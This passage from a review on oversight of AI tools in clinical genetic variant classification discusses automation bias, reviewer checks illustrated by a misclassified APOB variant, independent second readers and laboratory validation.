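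The clearest measurement of omission errors comes from an eye-tracking study in the same review. Ten breast-screening readers in the UK interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small, and its organisers had deliberately included many AI errors. Still, these readers could see the whole image, whereas a reviewer working from a shortlist of variants may not see the omitted variant at all.

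Results from pathology are more reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists diagnosed cases with and without AI. The displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and in 12 of those 120, adopting the AI's error made the pathologist's diagnosis worse. Pathologists' true susceptibility to wrong predictions is somewhat higher, because some would have been wrong anyway and had no correct diagnosis to lose. This AI's error rate was closer to that of a useful product, and the pathologists could check each prediction against the slide. A curator can similarly check a population frequency in seconds, but not the controls in an experiment.

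Studies of actual practice also have mixed results. *Black Box Warning* cites one in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics where researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments. They could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who didn't. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

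### Do explanations protect reviewers?

Explanations can help by giving a reviewer something to test. A reviewer may spot that step three of an argument relies on the wrong transcript, whereas they could only believe or doubt a bare "likely pathogenic". But an explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Sánchez adds that explanations computed after a prediction are approximations, so they may not describe how the system reached it.

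Three more experiments compared answers with and without explanations:

- Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians predictions from a deliberately biased AI, some with visual explanations, as AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports.
- A study in *Nature Medicine* asked primary care physicians and lay people to assess pictures of skin lesions, with or without a language model's explanation. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the results.
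- Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases.

| Study | Participants and cases | AI answer alone | AI answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sümer and colleagues | Geneticists, AI wrong | Accuracy down 21.3 points | Down 20.5 points |
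| AuntMinnieEurope | Clinicians, AI biased | 61.7% accurate | 63.9% accurate |
| DHInsights | Lay people, AI wrong | Accuracy down 14.6% | Down 21.1% |
| DHInsights | Physicians, overall | Accuracy up 25.8% | Up 17.7% |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Radiologists, all cases | Up 5.0 points | Up 12.2 points, with step-by-step reasoning |

The study of radiologists provides the best evidence for explanations. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. But asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers. It got 80% of the cases right, compared with 75% when it gave a standard answer. That difference is one case out of 20, which would add 5 points to the accuracy of any radiologist who followed the advice. Better advice could therefore account for much of the 7.2-point advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the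 standard answer. Another kind of explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, raised accuracy by only 2.5 points over no AI, a difference that could easily be chance.

The other studies found no significant effect of explanations on clinicians' accuracy. Geneticists who saw the maps lost more confidence when the AI was wrong than those who saw only the prediction, but they were misled about as often. More than a third of the usefulness ratings for the maps were the lowest possible score. *Human and computer attention in assessing genetic conditions* found in eye-tracking tests that people looked at quite different parts of a face from those the model relied on, which may explain the low ratings.

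Explanations made the lay participants more accurate when the AI was right and much less accurate when it was wrong, whereas physicians could compare the explanation with what they already knew. Curators are experts in the classification rules but not in every gene and experiment, so a curator who has never worked with ion channel recordings may read a paragraph about them much as a lay person would.

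Citations are the most important kind of explanation for a model's argument. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied their use by 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an answer from a system called CORA with the passages it cited. The physicians rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

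The risk appeared in the 48 decisions where the physician had been right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer 23 times out of 25 when they judged that no citation supported CORA's answer, but only 8 times out of 23 when they thought at least one did. No passage could have established a wrong answer, so most of the passages they accepted were presumably on the right topic but didn't prove the point. Reviewers could easily make the same mistake with a paper that describes the right gene but the wrong variant.

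These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random. Physicians whom CORA had already persuaded may have rated its citations more generously, in which case the high ratings resulted from being misled rather than causing it. Either way, these physicians had just read the passages, with the relevant sentences highlighted, specifically to judge support, which is more checking than a reviewer has done who only sees four references at the end of a paragraph.

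On this evidence, an explanation doesn't reliably protect a reviewer who can't check it independently. We don't yet know whether it helps a reviewer who can, because no study here varied the quality of the explanation while keeping the answer the same.

### When deferring to the tool reduces errors

People accept wrong advice, but they also reject correct advice. The pilot of version 4 showed that human classifiers make mistakes and disagree. If a tool is more accurate than its reviewers, their corrections can make the results worse.

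Chanda and colleagues report 171 decisions in which the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right. In 61 of them, the physician did not adopt the correct answer. Physicians abandoned a correct answer when CORA was wrong only 17 times. The counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of all decisions, so physicians would have done better by copying it every time than the 82.6% they achieved. Sánchez describes a larger gap in a trial with 50 physicians, who scored 74% on difficult cases with conventional resources and 76% with GPT-4 available, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

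Even the geneticists looking at faces gained overall. They gained 19.0 points when the AI was right and lost 21.3 when it was wrong, so if those figures held, an AI that was right more than 53% of the time would improve their average. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 participants, also in Sánchez's review, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cancers that surfaced between screening rounds did not become more common. Banning AI because of automation bias would have delayed diagnosis for some of these women.

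Deferring to the tool reduces errors when the tool is right more often than the reviewer in the cases where they disagree. Their overall accuracy isn't enough to show whether this is true. Suppose a tool is wrong about 50 of 1,000 variants and a reviewer working alone would be wrong about 80. Accepting every answer from the tool leaves 50 errors. If the reviewer checks the tool's work, catches half of its errors and wrongly overrules 3% of its 950 correct answers, there are about 54 errors (25 missed and 28.5 introduced), slightly more than without the check. If the reviewer wrongly overrules only 1%, the total is about 35, so the check is well worth having.

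This calculation counts all errors equally, but a false "pathogenic" can lead to irreversible surgery, while a false "uncertain" usually means more tests and a delay. A tool that makes fewer errors in total could still do more harm if more of them were false "pathogenic" results. It would also repeat the same mistake in every laboratory that used it, whereas two curators who misjudge an experiment may err in different directions.

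Curators already have good reason to accept the evidence points that a calibrated predictor assigns. Nobody has similarly justified accepting a language model's whole classifications without review. AIVA's 19% rate of disagreement with expert panels is well above the roughly 3% for curators in the version 4 pilot, though the variants and conditions differed.

Reviewers may also lose skill if they defer to a tool for years. Sánchez cites a study of four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. In procedures done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before the tool was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over those months could explain the drop, so this is only an early sign. But if AI use did cause it, a laboratory can't assume that the reviewers who now catch a tool's errors will still be able to after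 several years of agreeing with it.

### Where the risk sits in laboratory software

Prefilled criteria mainly raise the risk of commission errors. A reviewer who opens a variant and finds PS3 already marked as met at the strong level, with a reference, can agree at once, but disagreeing requires reading the paper and justifying a change. Criteria left blank raise the risk of omission errors, because a blank may mean that the evidence doesn't exist or that the software didn't search for it.

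A second reviewer may help less than it seems. Mastrianni and colleagues' prototype lets an analyst tag an AI-generated row as verified so that colleagues needn't repeat the work. This saves time if the analyst read the paper. But in an experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice misled physicians to a similar extent whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. A colleague's tag could therefore be as persuasive as the software's original suggestion, even if the colleague had only glanced at that suggestion.

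Ranked lists are accurate enough to be useful and to encourage reviewers to stop reading early. *Evaluation of an automated genome interpretation model for rare disease* (2023) tested a model on 180 cases that people had already solved at Baylor Genetics, a clinical laboratory. The model ranked the reported variant among the top ten in 174 of them. Its success rate was lower with the patient's DNA alone (53 of 57 cases) than when DNA from both parents was also available (121 of 123). The model was also less accurate when the patient's symptoms were incompletely described, so a reviewer has most reason to read further down the list in those cases.

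Ranking a variant first can also make it seem more credible than it is. Ruzicka, Ravel and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Evaluation of an AI System for Streamlined Variant Interpretation*, tested a commercial program called DiagAI on the exomes of 966 adults with unexplained kidney disease. Geneticists had found the cause in 196 of them. When given the patients' symptoms, DiagAI ranked the diagnostic variant first in 74% of those 196. But it produces a shortlist for every exome, including the 770 in which geneticists had found no cause, and rank alone doesn't show whether the top variant is a likely cause or only the strongest of several weak candidates.

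Filtering carries the most serious risk of omission, because the reviewer never sees the variants it removes. DiagAI's shortlists saved much reading, with a median of 12 variants, but left out 10 of the 196 diagnostic variants. ClinVar listed five of the ten as benign and three as uncertain or disputed. Another was a low-quality reading, and the last was in a gene where disease requires two altered copies and DiagAI had found no convincing second variant. Geneticists had recognised these variants partly from recent research and from their knowledge of kidney genes.

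The five "benign" variants show how a filter can preserve old mistakes. DiagAI learned from ClinVar classifications and also uses ClinVar entries when it scores a variant. If an entry wrongly lists a variant as benign, the program drops the variant, no reviewer considers it, and the laboratory has no occasion to submit a correction. Non-AI software that removes known benign variants by a fixed rule has the same weakness.

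DiagAI also tags the exomes most likely to contain a diagnosis. It tagged 112 of the 196 solved cases and 57 of the 770 unsolved ones. The tags help in deciding which cases to read first, but a laboratory that read only the tagged exomes would have missed 84 diagnoses (43%).

Fully automatic classification can hide variants in the same way. Gall, Smart and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of an automated approach for variant interpretation*, ran a program on variants from carrier screening, which tests whether healthy people could pass a disease on to their children. The program called 22.6% of the variants with well-supported ClinVar entries in a pathogenic class negative. If a laboratory had sent only the positive results to a reviewer, even a perfectly vigilant one would have missed these variants.

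All of these tests include only the diagnoses that people had already made. Some of the 57 unsolved exomes that DiagAI tagged may contain a cause that the geneticists overlooked, but all 57 count as the program's mistakes in the published figures.

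## Checking one argument step by step

A reviewer who reads a model's argument from start to finish will mostly judge whether it makes sense, and a wrong argument can often seem sensible. Splitting the review into separate checks is safer, provided the result of each check doesn't depend on how well the argument reads. Most of the rules and tools for the eight checks below already exist, but nobody appears to have tested the checks as a sequence. A misclassification from Denmark illustrates what each check can do.

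### A variant reported for the wrong disease

Danish researchers sequenced the DNA of children with cancer and also looked for variants linked to other treatable diseases. *Actionability and familial uptake following opportunistic genomic screening* (Hammer-Hansen, Stoltze and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened to the 19 children, out of 595, who had such a variant. One was a five-year-old with the variant *APOB* c.11330C>A. The team reported it as likely pathogenic for familial hypercholesterolemia, an inherited disorder that raises LDL cholesterol and can cause early heart disease.

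*APOB* codes for the main protein of the LDL particles that carry cholesterol in the blood. Some *APOB* variants cause familial hypercholesterolemia, but this one is truncating, meaning it puts a stop signal partway through the protein. Truncating *APOB* variants are associated with hypobetalipoproteinemia, in which cholesterol is unusually low. *Hypocholesterolemia in liver and cardiovascular disease* cites a study of 57,973 people in which carriers of such variants had LDL cholesterol 43 mg/dL lower and a 72% lower risk of coronary heart disease than non-carriers. The report therefore warned the family about a risk that was probably lower than average. The carriers' real problem may be fatty liver, which *Rare Protein-Truncating Variants in APOB, Lower Low-Density Lipoprotein Cholesterol* lists as a feature of the low-cholesterol disorder.

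The mistake is easy to make because a very similar statement is true. In familial hypercholesterolemia caused by *APOB*, the cell makes the protein, but it binds poorly to the LDL receptor, so LDL particles stay in the blood. "Loss of function in *APOB* causes high cholesterol" fairly describes that defect. A truncating variant instead stops the cell from making the complete protein, and carriers have fewer particles.

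Databases contain the same confusion. Bourbon, Alves and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spectrum of Genetic Causes of Familial Hypercholesterolemia Phenotype* that submitters had wrongly linked 61% of the *APOB* variants in ClinVar to both high and low cholesterol. Variants in *PCSK9*, another cholesterol gene, can be confused in a similar way. Overactive forms of the PCSK9 protein raise cholesterol and truncating variants lower it, yet two of the 18 *PCSK9* variants that ClinVar lists in a pathogenic class are truncating.

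We reconstructed the following score for illustration only. The Danish team was still moving from a local standard to the ACMG/AMP rules and may have weighed the evidence differently. A truncating variant gets 8 points for loss of function (PVS1) and 1 for rarity (PM2). The total of 9 classifies it as likely pathogenic, with a calculated 98.8% probability of being pathogenic. In the UK, Durkie and colleagues still give rarity 2 points, so a British laboratory making the same mistake would reach 10 points and call the variant pathogenic.

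### The eight checks

The times in the table are our rough estimates, because published figures cover whole variants or cases instead of single checks.

| Check | Error it catches | Errors it misses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Variant and transcript | Evidence about a different variant, or a wrongly predicted effect | A wrong disease or mechanism | A few minutes |
| 2. Gene, disease and mechanism | A real effect linked to the wrong disease | Misread papers | Minutes for a well-studied gene, an hour or more for a new one |
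| 3. Cited passages | Invented or misread evidence | Papers that the argument omits | 10 to 30 minutes per paper |
| 4. Criteria and strengths | A criterion that is not met, or has too many points | Flaws in the rules themselves | A few minutes per criterion |
| 5. Overlap | One piece of evidence counted under two criteria | Hidden links, such as one child in two papers | About five minutes |
| 6. Fresh search | Contrary evidence that the argument omits | Unpublished or inaccessible evidence | 30 minutes to several hours |
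| 7. Patient's features | A variant that does not explain this patient | Errors in patients with common symptoms or none | Minutes, or weeks if the patient needs a test |
| 8. Total | Wrong arithmetic, or a class that does not follow from the points | Any criterion that was wrongly accepted | A minute |

A full review takes too long to do for every variant on a shortlist. *Balancing automation and expertise*, a study of genes that cause lupus, assumes an average of five minutes to review a variant on an integrated software platform and 10 to 15 minutes by hand. The eight checks make more sense for the one or two variants that a laboratory intends to report.

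Laboratories probably have time to check the argument in those cases. *Exploring the strengths and limitations of AI-driven variant prioritization versus manual curation* estimates from experience that a difficult immune-disease case takes four to eight hours by hand and one to two hours with AI. If AI saves even two hours on a case, the laboratory can spend one of them checking the argument and still finish sooner than it would by hand.

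The first two checks come early because they take little effort and can make the rest unnecessary. For example, if an experiment tested a different variant, the reviewer has no reason to grade it.

### Is it the right variant, and does it cause this disease?

The reviewer starts with an unambiguous identifier, such as the variant's genome position or its number in ClinVar. ClinGen's curation software requires a number from ClinVar or ClinGen's own registry before a curator can begin. The software then names the variant using the MANE Select transcript, the agreed reference version of the gene's RNA, if the gene has one.

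Variant names alone are unreliable, even when software generates them. In *Toward streamline variant classification*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran three popular annotation programs on 164,549 ClinVar variants. The programs agreed on the DNA-level name for 58.5% and on the predicted effect for 85.6%. Many of the differences are harmless. For example, programs can name the same *BRCA2* deletion c.31_32 or c.35_36, depending on which end of a repeated stretch they count from.

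Other differences change a variant's class. When a program's annotation differed from ClinVar's on whether a variant destroys the gene's function, the variant could lose the 8 points for PVS1. Depending on the program, 56% to 67% of the pathogenic variants with such a difference apparently fell to a lower class.

A reviewer can check by hand whether the DNA and protein names of the *APOB* variant match. Three DNA letters code for each amino acid, so letter 11,330 is the second letter of the code for amino acid 3,777. The protein name, p.Ser3777Ter, means that the serine at that position is replaced by a stop. Changing the middle letter of the serine code TCA from C to A gives TAA, a stop signal. The names therefore match, and the variant passes the first check.

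In *TRACE*, Goel (2026) proposes looking beyond the standard transcript only if another one could alter the variant's predicted effect or determine whether a criterion applies. If an experiment used a version of the protein that plays no part in the disease, Goel would give it no points rather than count it as weaker evidence. Goel expects the first stage of this extra review to take minutes and to be needed for a minority of variants. The proposal hasn't yet been tested.

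Truncating variants deserve this attention because many do less damage than software predicts. *Advanced variant classification framework reduces the false positive rate* examined 1,113 variants in 22 recessive disease genes, all of which software had confidently predicted would destroy gene function. The researchers judged that 27.3% of the variants probably would not. Some affected a part of the gene that cells rarely use, and others were technical errors. The variants came from gnomAD, a general-population database, so the share is probably lower among variants found in patients with a matching disease.

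For the second check, the reviewer writes a sentence naming the gene, the variant's effect, the disease and the inheritance pattern, then looks for a source that supports the whole sentence. For the *APOB* variant, the sentence would be "Losing one working copy of *APOB* causes familial hypercholesterolemia." The literature on truncating *APOB* variants contradicts this.

A reviewer who relied on some common shortcuts would miss the problem. *Application of the ACMG/AMP Framework to Capture Evidence* recommends several resources for deciding whether loss of function is a disease mechanism. Two of them, pLI and LOEUF, measure how rarely people in the general population carry variants that disable the gene, but they don't identify a disease. ClinGen's haploinsufficiency score, which rates the evidence that losing one copy of a gene causes disease, is more useful, but only if the reviewer looks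 up which disease the curators evaluated.

Automated rules can have the same gap. Eisenhart and colleagues describe PVS1 in their program as a test of whether a variant causes loss of function in a gene where this is "a known mechanism of disease". Loss of *APOB* function is a known mechanism of disease, but not of familial hypercholesterolemia. A reviewer who sees PVS1 in a program's output should therefore ask which disease it refers to.

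Without PVS1, the *APOB* variant has 1 point and a calculated probability of 19%, so it is of uncertain significance for familial hypercholesterolemia. Even 19% is probably too high, because the formula starts from a general prior and leaves out the evidence that these variants lower cholesterol. The 8 points could still be valid for hypobetalipoproteinemia, which may be why Hammer-Hansen and colleagues' table still lists the variant as likely pathogenic under the ACMG/AMP rules, with a footnote about the correct disease.

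The same table contains a second truncating *APOB* variant, c.10134delG, with no such footnote. The paper lists it under familial hypercholesterolemia, although the child who carried it had normal cholesterol. The child was advised to have a check-up as an adult, and the family did not see a genetic counsellor. A reviewer who finds an error about mechanism should search the laboratory's records for other variants of the same type in that gene.

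### Do the papers support the points?

All 3,185 PubMed identifiers that *OtoVCE*'s language model cited were real, but a person still has to read the papers. *A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments* combined an automatic reference check with a review of 200 sampled abstracts by two people.

It helps to open the paper before rereading the model's sentence about it. The reviewer finds the variant in it and notes the type of experiment, the result, the normal comparison and the controls. Saadat and Fellay's system, AcmGENTIC, fills in a form with similar details for each experiment and shows where the supporting text is.

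AcmGENTIC also records whether it matched the variant to the paper by an exact name, by a similar name, or because the paper tested only one variant in the gene. The reviewer should check the last two kinds of match more closely. The reviewer should also read the figures, because the version Saadat and Fellay tested can miss details in them.

This check would not have caught the *APOB* error. The points for a truncating variant come from the DNA change and the points for rarity come from a population database, so there may have been no papers to misread.

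The fourth check compares each criterion with the exact wording of the relevant rules, which can differ greatly from the general version. FDA's *Genetic Database Recognition Decision Summary for ClinGen Expert Curated Human Variant Data* reproduces the rules of ClinGen's panel for inherited heart muscle disease. Under those rules, criterion PS3 requires an experiment in a mammal engineered to carry the variant. So an argument that gives 4 points to an experiment in cultured cells fails, however clear the result.

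The number of patients needed also varies. The heart panel gives 1 point for at least two unrelated patients with the variant, 2 points for six and 4 points for 15. Durkie and colleagues' general guidelines allow 2 points for two patients if the variant is absent from gnomAD. An argument based on four patients could therefore earn 1 or 2 points, and near a threshold that difference decides the variant's class.

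Combining two sets of guidelines can produce a total that neither allows. UK guidelines give 2 points for rarity but only 1 for a computer prediction, while ClinGen gives 1 point for rarity and up to 4 for a prediction. Taking the higher figure from each gives 6 points, enough for "likely pathogenic" on rarity and a prediction alone. Durkie and colleagues limit predictions to 1 point to prevent this. A language model may well have been trained on both sets, so the reviewer should write down which one applies before checking the strength of any evidence.

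There was no panel wording to consult for the *APOB* variant. Bourbon and colleagues report that the familial hypercholesterolemia panel has published rules for *LDLR*, the gene for the LDL receptor, and is still developing rules for the other genes. Using the *LDLR* rules would have made the mistake more likely, because truncating variants in *LDLR* do cause high cholesterol.

The fifth check looks for overlap. Durkie and colleagues list many combinations that curators should avoid:

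- PVS1 should not appear with PP3, because both would credit a predicted effect of the same variant. It also excludes PM1, PM4 and PP2.
- If a patient's distinctive symptoms have already increased the strength of PS2, they should not earn further points under PP4.
- PM1 and PM5 can appear together only if they rest on different evidence. A known harmful variant at the same position can't support both.

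A British group that works on cancer genes has published a grid covering every pair of criteria, so checking the pairs takes little time. The reviewer also has to compare the ages, families and hospitals in the case reports to find any child who appears in two papers.

The official list may also allow some overlap between types of evidence. Durkie and colleagues treat predictions and protein experiments as independent evidence for missense variants, but *P-KNN* found that adding the two overstated pathogenicity. A reviewer should be cautious if the variant's class depends on counting both in full. The *APOB* argument passes this check because a truncating effect and rarity are an accepted combination.

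### What did the argument leave out?

The reviewer needs to run a separate search with different terms to find papers that the argument omits. AcmGENTIC, for example, finds papers through a variant's rsID, a database number that some variants don't have and many older papers don't use. The reviewer can also search for the protein change, the variant's older names and the names of close variants. Durkie and colleagues also suggest asking other laboratories for their evidence, which may include unpublished cases.

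The search should also cover the type of variant without naming the suspected disease. A search for c.11330C>A and familial hypercholesterolemia might return nothing that contradicts the argument, while a search for truncating variants in *APOB* quickly leads to papers on low cholesterol. This check could have caught the Danish error if the second check had failed, but only with the broader search.

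It is hard to know when to stop searching for evidence. Goel's rule for transcripts would work here too. The reviewer would stop when more evidence is unlikely to change the interpretation, record what remains unresolved, and state what should prompt another review.

For the seventh check, Durkie and colleagues have the referring clinician ask, "Is this patient's clinical phenotype consistent with the genetic variant identified?" In the Danish case, there was almost nothing to compare with the variant, because the child had been sequenced for cancer and nobody had measured the child's cholesterol. This check gives much less protection than usual when a finding is unrelated to the reason for testing.

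The family's history was also ambiguous. One close relative had low cholesterol, another had raised cholesterol, and a grandmother had developed cerebrovascular disease early. Raised cholesterol in a relative is relevant only if that relative carries the variant, but a reader who already believed the diagnosis could have taken both the raised cholesterol and the grandmother's disease as confirmation.

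Even a normal cholesterol result in a carrier would not have settled the question. Bourbon and colleagues estimate that only about 50% to 70% of people with an *APOB* variant that can cause high cholesterol develop it. Unusually low cholesterol in several carriers would have been much stronger evidence of a mistake.

Clinical follow-up can still be very informative. In the Danish study, three other findings went from likely pathogenic to uncertain after the families had clinical assessments and the team applied the ACMG/AMP rules. One was a variant in *FBN1*, the gene for Marfan syndrome. The child's mother carried it too, and her eye and heart examinations were normal. Including the *APOB* variant, at least four of the 19 original reports were wrong or overstated.

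The reviewer then adds up only the points that remain, without looking at the model's total. ClinGen's software calculates the variant's class automatically, and a curator who chooses a different one has to give a reason. The software also lists criteria that are "not met" separately from those "not yet evaluated", so a reviewer can tell whether a missing criterion was considered.

Besides the point total, Durkie and colleagues generally require a variant to meet at least two criteria to leave the uncertain class, unless it is benign because it is very common. PVS1 alone would therefore leave the *APOB* variant uncertain despite its 8 points. In the reconstruction, the second criterion is rarity. Many harmless variants are also rare, so the two-criteria rule adds little protection here.

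### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who already knows the model's conclusion may carry out all eight checks less critically. The reviewer can reduce this risk by recording their own classification, with the criteria used and the strength of each, before seeing the model's.

None of the genetics studies described so far tests whether this reduces errors. Evidence from other fields is mixed, since people who had committed to a correct answer sometimes abandoned it after seeing wrong advice. The more certain benefit is a record of how the reviewer's classification changed. If a reviewer moves a variant from uncertain to likely pathogenic after reading the model's argument, a colleague can ask which paper justified the change.

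The drawback is that a reviewer who has to find and grade all the evidence first saves little time by using the AI. A faster version would show the passages that the model found but hide the variant class and evidence strengths it assigned until the reviewer has graded the passages. This division of work seems sensible because the models that Saadat and Fellay tested were much better at recognising the direction of an experiment's evidence than at grading its strength.

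ClinGen's software already separates evidence from judgement. When a curator adds evidence from a paper, the shared view of the variant shows it to every other curator, but not whether the first curator considered a criterion met. Hiding the model's grades would apply the same principle to AI, but the reviewer would still need the fresh search because the model chose the passages.

### A second reader who has not seen the first verdict

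Suppose a laboratory receives 100 wrong arguments and its first reader catches 70% of them. If a second reader is equally good and makes mistakes independently, that reader catches 21 of the remaining 30, and 9 get through.

Now suppose the second reader also misses 20 of the 30 errors that the first reader missed, so those 20 get through. The second reader may still catch 70 of the original 100, so testing each reader separately would give the same results in both situations. The laboratory can find the overlap only by checking whether both readers miss the same errors.

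A second reader's independence can matter more than their skill. An independent second reader who catches half of all errors would leave 15, while the more skilled reader who shares the first reader's blind spots would leave 20. An independent reader who catches only a third of all errors would also leave 20.

Readers are likely to share mistakes when they start from the same material. If the second reader sees only the first reader's summary, they won't notice that the first reader misread an experiment. Two readers who work separately can also share a false belief, such as that a truncating variant is always evidence for the disease under consideration. For the *APOB* variant, a lipid specialist might have been a better second reader than another general curator, because the direction of the effect is basic knowledge in that field.

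Independent reading also produces more false alarms. Suppose the laboratory receives another 900 arguments, all correct, and each reader wrongly objects to 5% of them. One reader would object to 45. With two independent readers, about 88 would draw at least one objection (900 × (1 − 0.95²) = 87.75). Somebody has to resolve these objections, or the laboratory will call more variants uncertain and miss diagnoses.

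According to the FDA, ClinGen requires at least two people to take part in each variant curation. If one curator prepares the evidence, two "blinded" experts review it, and the whole panel considers the variant if they disagree or if either has concerns about a criterion. If two curators have worked independently, the panel reviews the result directly. When no class gets a majority, the panel can leave the variant unclassified or choose the more cautious class.

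The FDA concluded that these procedures give reasonable assurance of accurate classifications. It reviewed the process and examples of the results, but did not compare blinded reviewers with reviewers who could see each other's verdicts. The two experts also review the first curator's work, so they are probably blind only to each other's verdicts. The procedure shows that independent review is practical in genetics, but not how many errors it prevents.

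The choice of which variants get a second reading matters too. The Danish team discussed difficult cases in a group of specialists, but nobody brought the *APOB* variant to the group. Hammer-Hansen and colleagues concluded that it would have been better to discuss every variant before reporting it. If the first reader decides which cases are difficult, nobody else checks the mistakes that reader is confident about.

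If a full second curation of every reported variant is too expensive, a laboratory could ask a second reader to repeat only the checks on mechanism, cited passages and contrary evidence, without seeing the first reader's notes. A fluent argument is most likely to mislead at those steps, and the other steps are easier to support with software.

### A second model that argues the opposite

A laboratory can also ask another model to make the best case against the first model's classification. For example, it might ask why the *APOB* variant would not cause familial hypercholesterolemia. A capable model might well point out that truncating *APOB* variants lower cholesterol, which a reviewer could confirm in minutes.

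None of the genetics studies described so far tested this method either. In *OtoVCE*, the language model extracted quantitative evidence for 11.6 times as many variants when the prompt included a mechanism cue, which offers some indirect support. A model instructed to look for contrary evidence could plausibly find evidence that the first model missed.

A model told to argue against a classification will usually produce an argument, whether or not a good one exists. It may exaggerate a weak experiment or treat a minor limitation as decisive. A reviewer faced with two persuasive arguments could settle on "uncertain" as a compromise, even when one of them is wrong.

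The reviewer should therefore use the opposing model to find possible errors, and should not count its classification as a vote. A useful request would name each criterion and ask for a specific passage, patient or rule that contradicts it. The reviewer then checks those items as in any other argument. If the model finds no valid contradiction, the reviewer keeps the original classification.

The arithmetic for two readers also applies to two models. Both may have learned from the same papers and the same mistaken ClinVar entries, and giving them the same search results makes their errors even more alike. Using a different model with its own search is better, although nobody has measured how independent such a pair would be on rare variants. Generating the second answer takes very little work, so most of the added time goes to a person checking it.

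### Extra review near a threshold

A laboratory with little time could reserve its most thorough review for variants close to a class boundary, where one wrong point can change a patient's care. The evidence that these variants behave differently is fairly good. *Distinct rates of VUS reclassification are observed when subclassifying VUS* followed 151,368 variants from four laboratories and found that uncertain variants changed class at different rates depending on their level of evidence. This finding supports using the score to set priorities, but the study did not test whether extra review prevents mistakes.

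Results from *OtoVCE* suggest that such a review could also find missed diagnoses. Its fixed rules left 2,389 variants uncertain, of which 211 were one supporting item short of likely pathogenic. The databases used in the test put 207 of those 211 (98.1%) in one of the pathogenic classes. The usual formula gives variants like these, with 5 points, only an 81% chance of being pathogenic.

The difference probably comes largely from the choice of test variants, all of which were already classified. A laboratory's own uncertain variants would include many that nobody has been able to resolve. Even so, reviewing only the variants just above the threshold, and not those just below it, would be a mistake.

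Extra review of variants that score near a classification boundary would not reliably have caught the *APOB* error. At 9 points, the variant was 3 points above the minimum for likely pathogenic, so it looked secure. Recalculating the score with each criterion removed in turn is a better way to decide which variants need extra review, since without PVS1 the total falls from 9 to 1.

That trigger would flag most truncating variants, because PVS1 usually supplies most of their points. Giving them all a full second review could overwhelm a small laboratory. Repeating only the mechanism check would take a few minutes for a well-studied gene, and it would have been enough in the Danish case.

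## What the laboratory must validate, monitor and answer for

Carefully checking the AI system's reasoning in one case protects that patient, but it doesn't measure how often the system is wrong or how often reviewers notice. Both rates can change even if the laboratory changes nothing. To measure them, the laboratory has to test the system before and during use and audit its reviewers. It also has legal duties for its results and obligations to patients whose results later change.

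### Testing the system before use

A laboratory validates a new method by showing that it performs well enough for patient care. *Validation and Implementation of Emedgene Variant Interpretation and Reporting Software* describes how Stanford Medicine's clinical genomics laboratory did this when it adopted Emedgene, a commercial program that uses AI to prioritise variants and helps staff write reports. The laboratory ran 37 datasets through the program, seven from standard reference samples and 30 from past cases in which it had already reported 88 variants. Staff compared the program's annotations, filters and finished reports with the known answers, and repeated some runs to check whether the results were consistent. The program met every benchmark.

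This is a reasonable test of whether software finds and reports known variants, but 88 variants is a small sample. Even if a program found all 88, the laboratory could be only 95% confident that the program would miss fewer than about 3.4% of similar variants. The published summary also does not describe any scoring of written reasons, which a laboratory would need before relying on a model's argument.

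Past cases are poor tests of a language model if the laboratory has already submitted them to ClinVar, because the model may have learned the answers in training or may look them up. Variants the laboratory has classified but not yet submitted are better, provided the model can't look up other laboratories' conclusions about them.

The mix of classes matters as much as the number of variants. If 90 of 100 test variants are pathogenic, a system that always answers "pathogenic" scores 90%. Uncertain variants should make up the largest share of the test, because AIVA raised about one in six uncertain variants to a pathogenic class. If a system makes that mistake on 8 of 50 uncertain variants (16%), the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 29%. With 32 mistakes in 200, the range narrows to 12–22%. The test also needs benign variants, because several models tended to mark criteria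 as met and to classify experimental results as evidence of damage.

The laboratory should score the model's reasons separately from the class it assigns to the variant. For each argument, a curator would record whether the model identified the right variant, cited passages that support each claim, applied the right criterion at the right strength, and included contrary evidence. If 90 of 100 arguments reach the right class but 20 of those 90 rely on a criterion that the cited paper doesn't support, a laboratory that scored only the class would approve the system based on 90 correct results, although only 70 of the arguments are sound.

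### Different answers to the same question

Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, found that one run of their GPT-4 test was not enough, though they had expected it to be. Aronson, Machini and colleagues explain why in *Preparing to Integrate Generative Pretrained Transformer Series 4 models*. The researchers gave GPT-4 an article and a variant, and asked whether the article contained experimental evidence about that variant. If GPT-4 found some, they used a second prompt to ask whether the evidence was pathogenic, benign, or intermediate or inconclusive. They refined the prompts on 45 articles and tested them on 72 others that geneticists or genetic counsellors had labelled.

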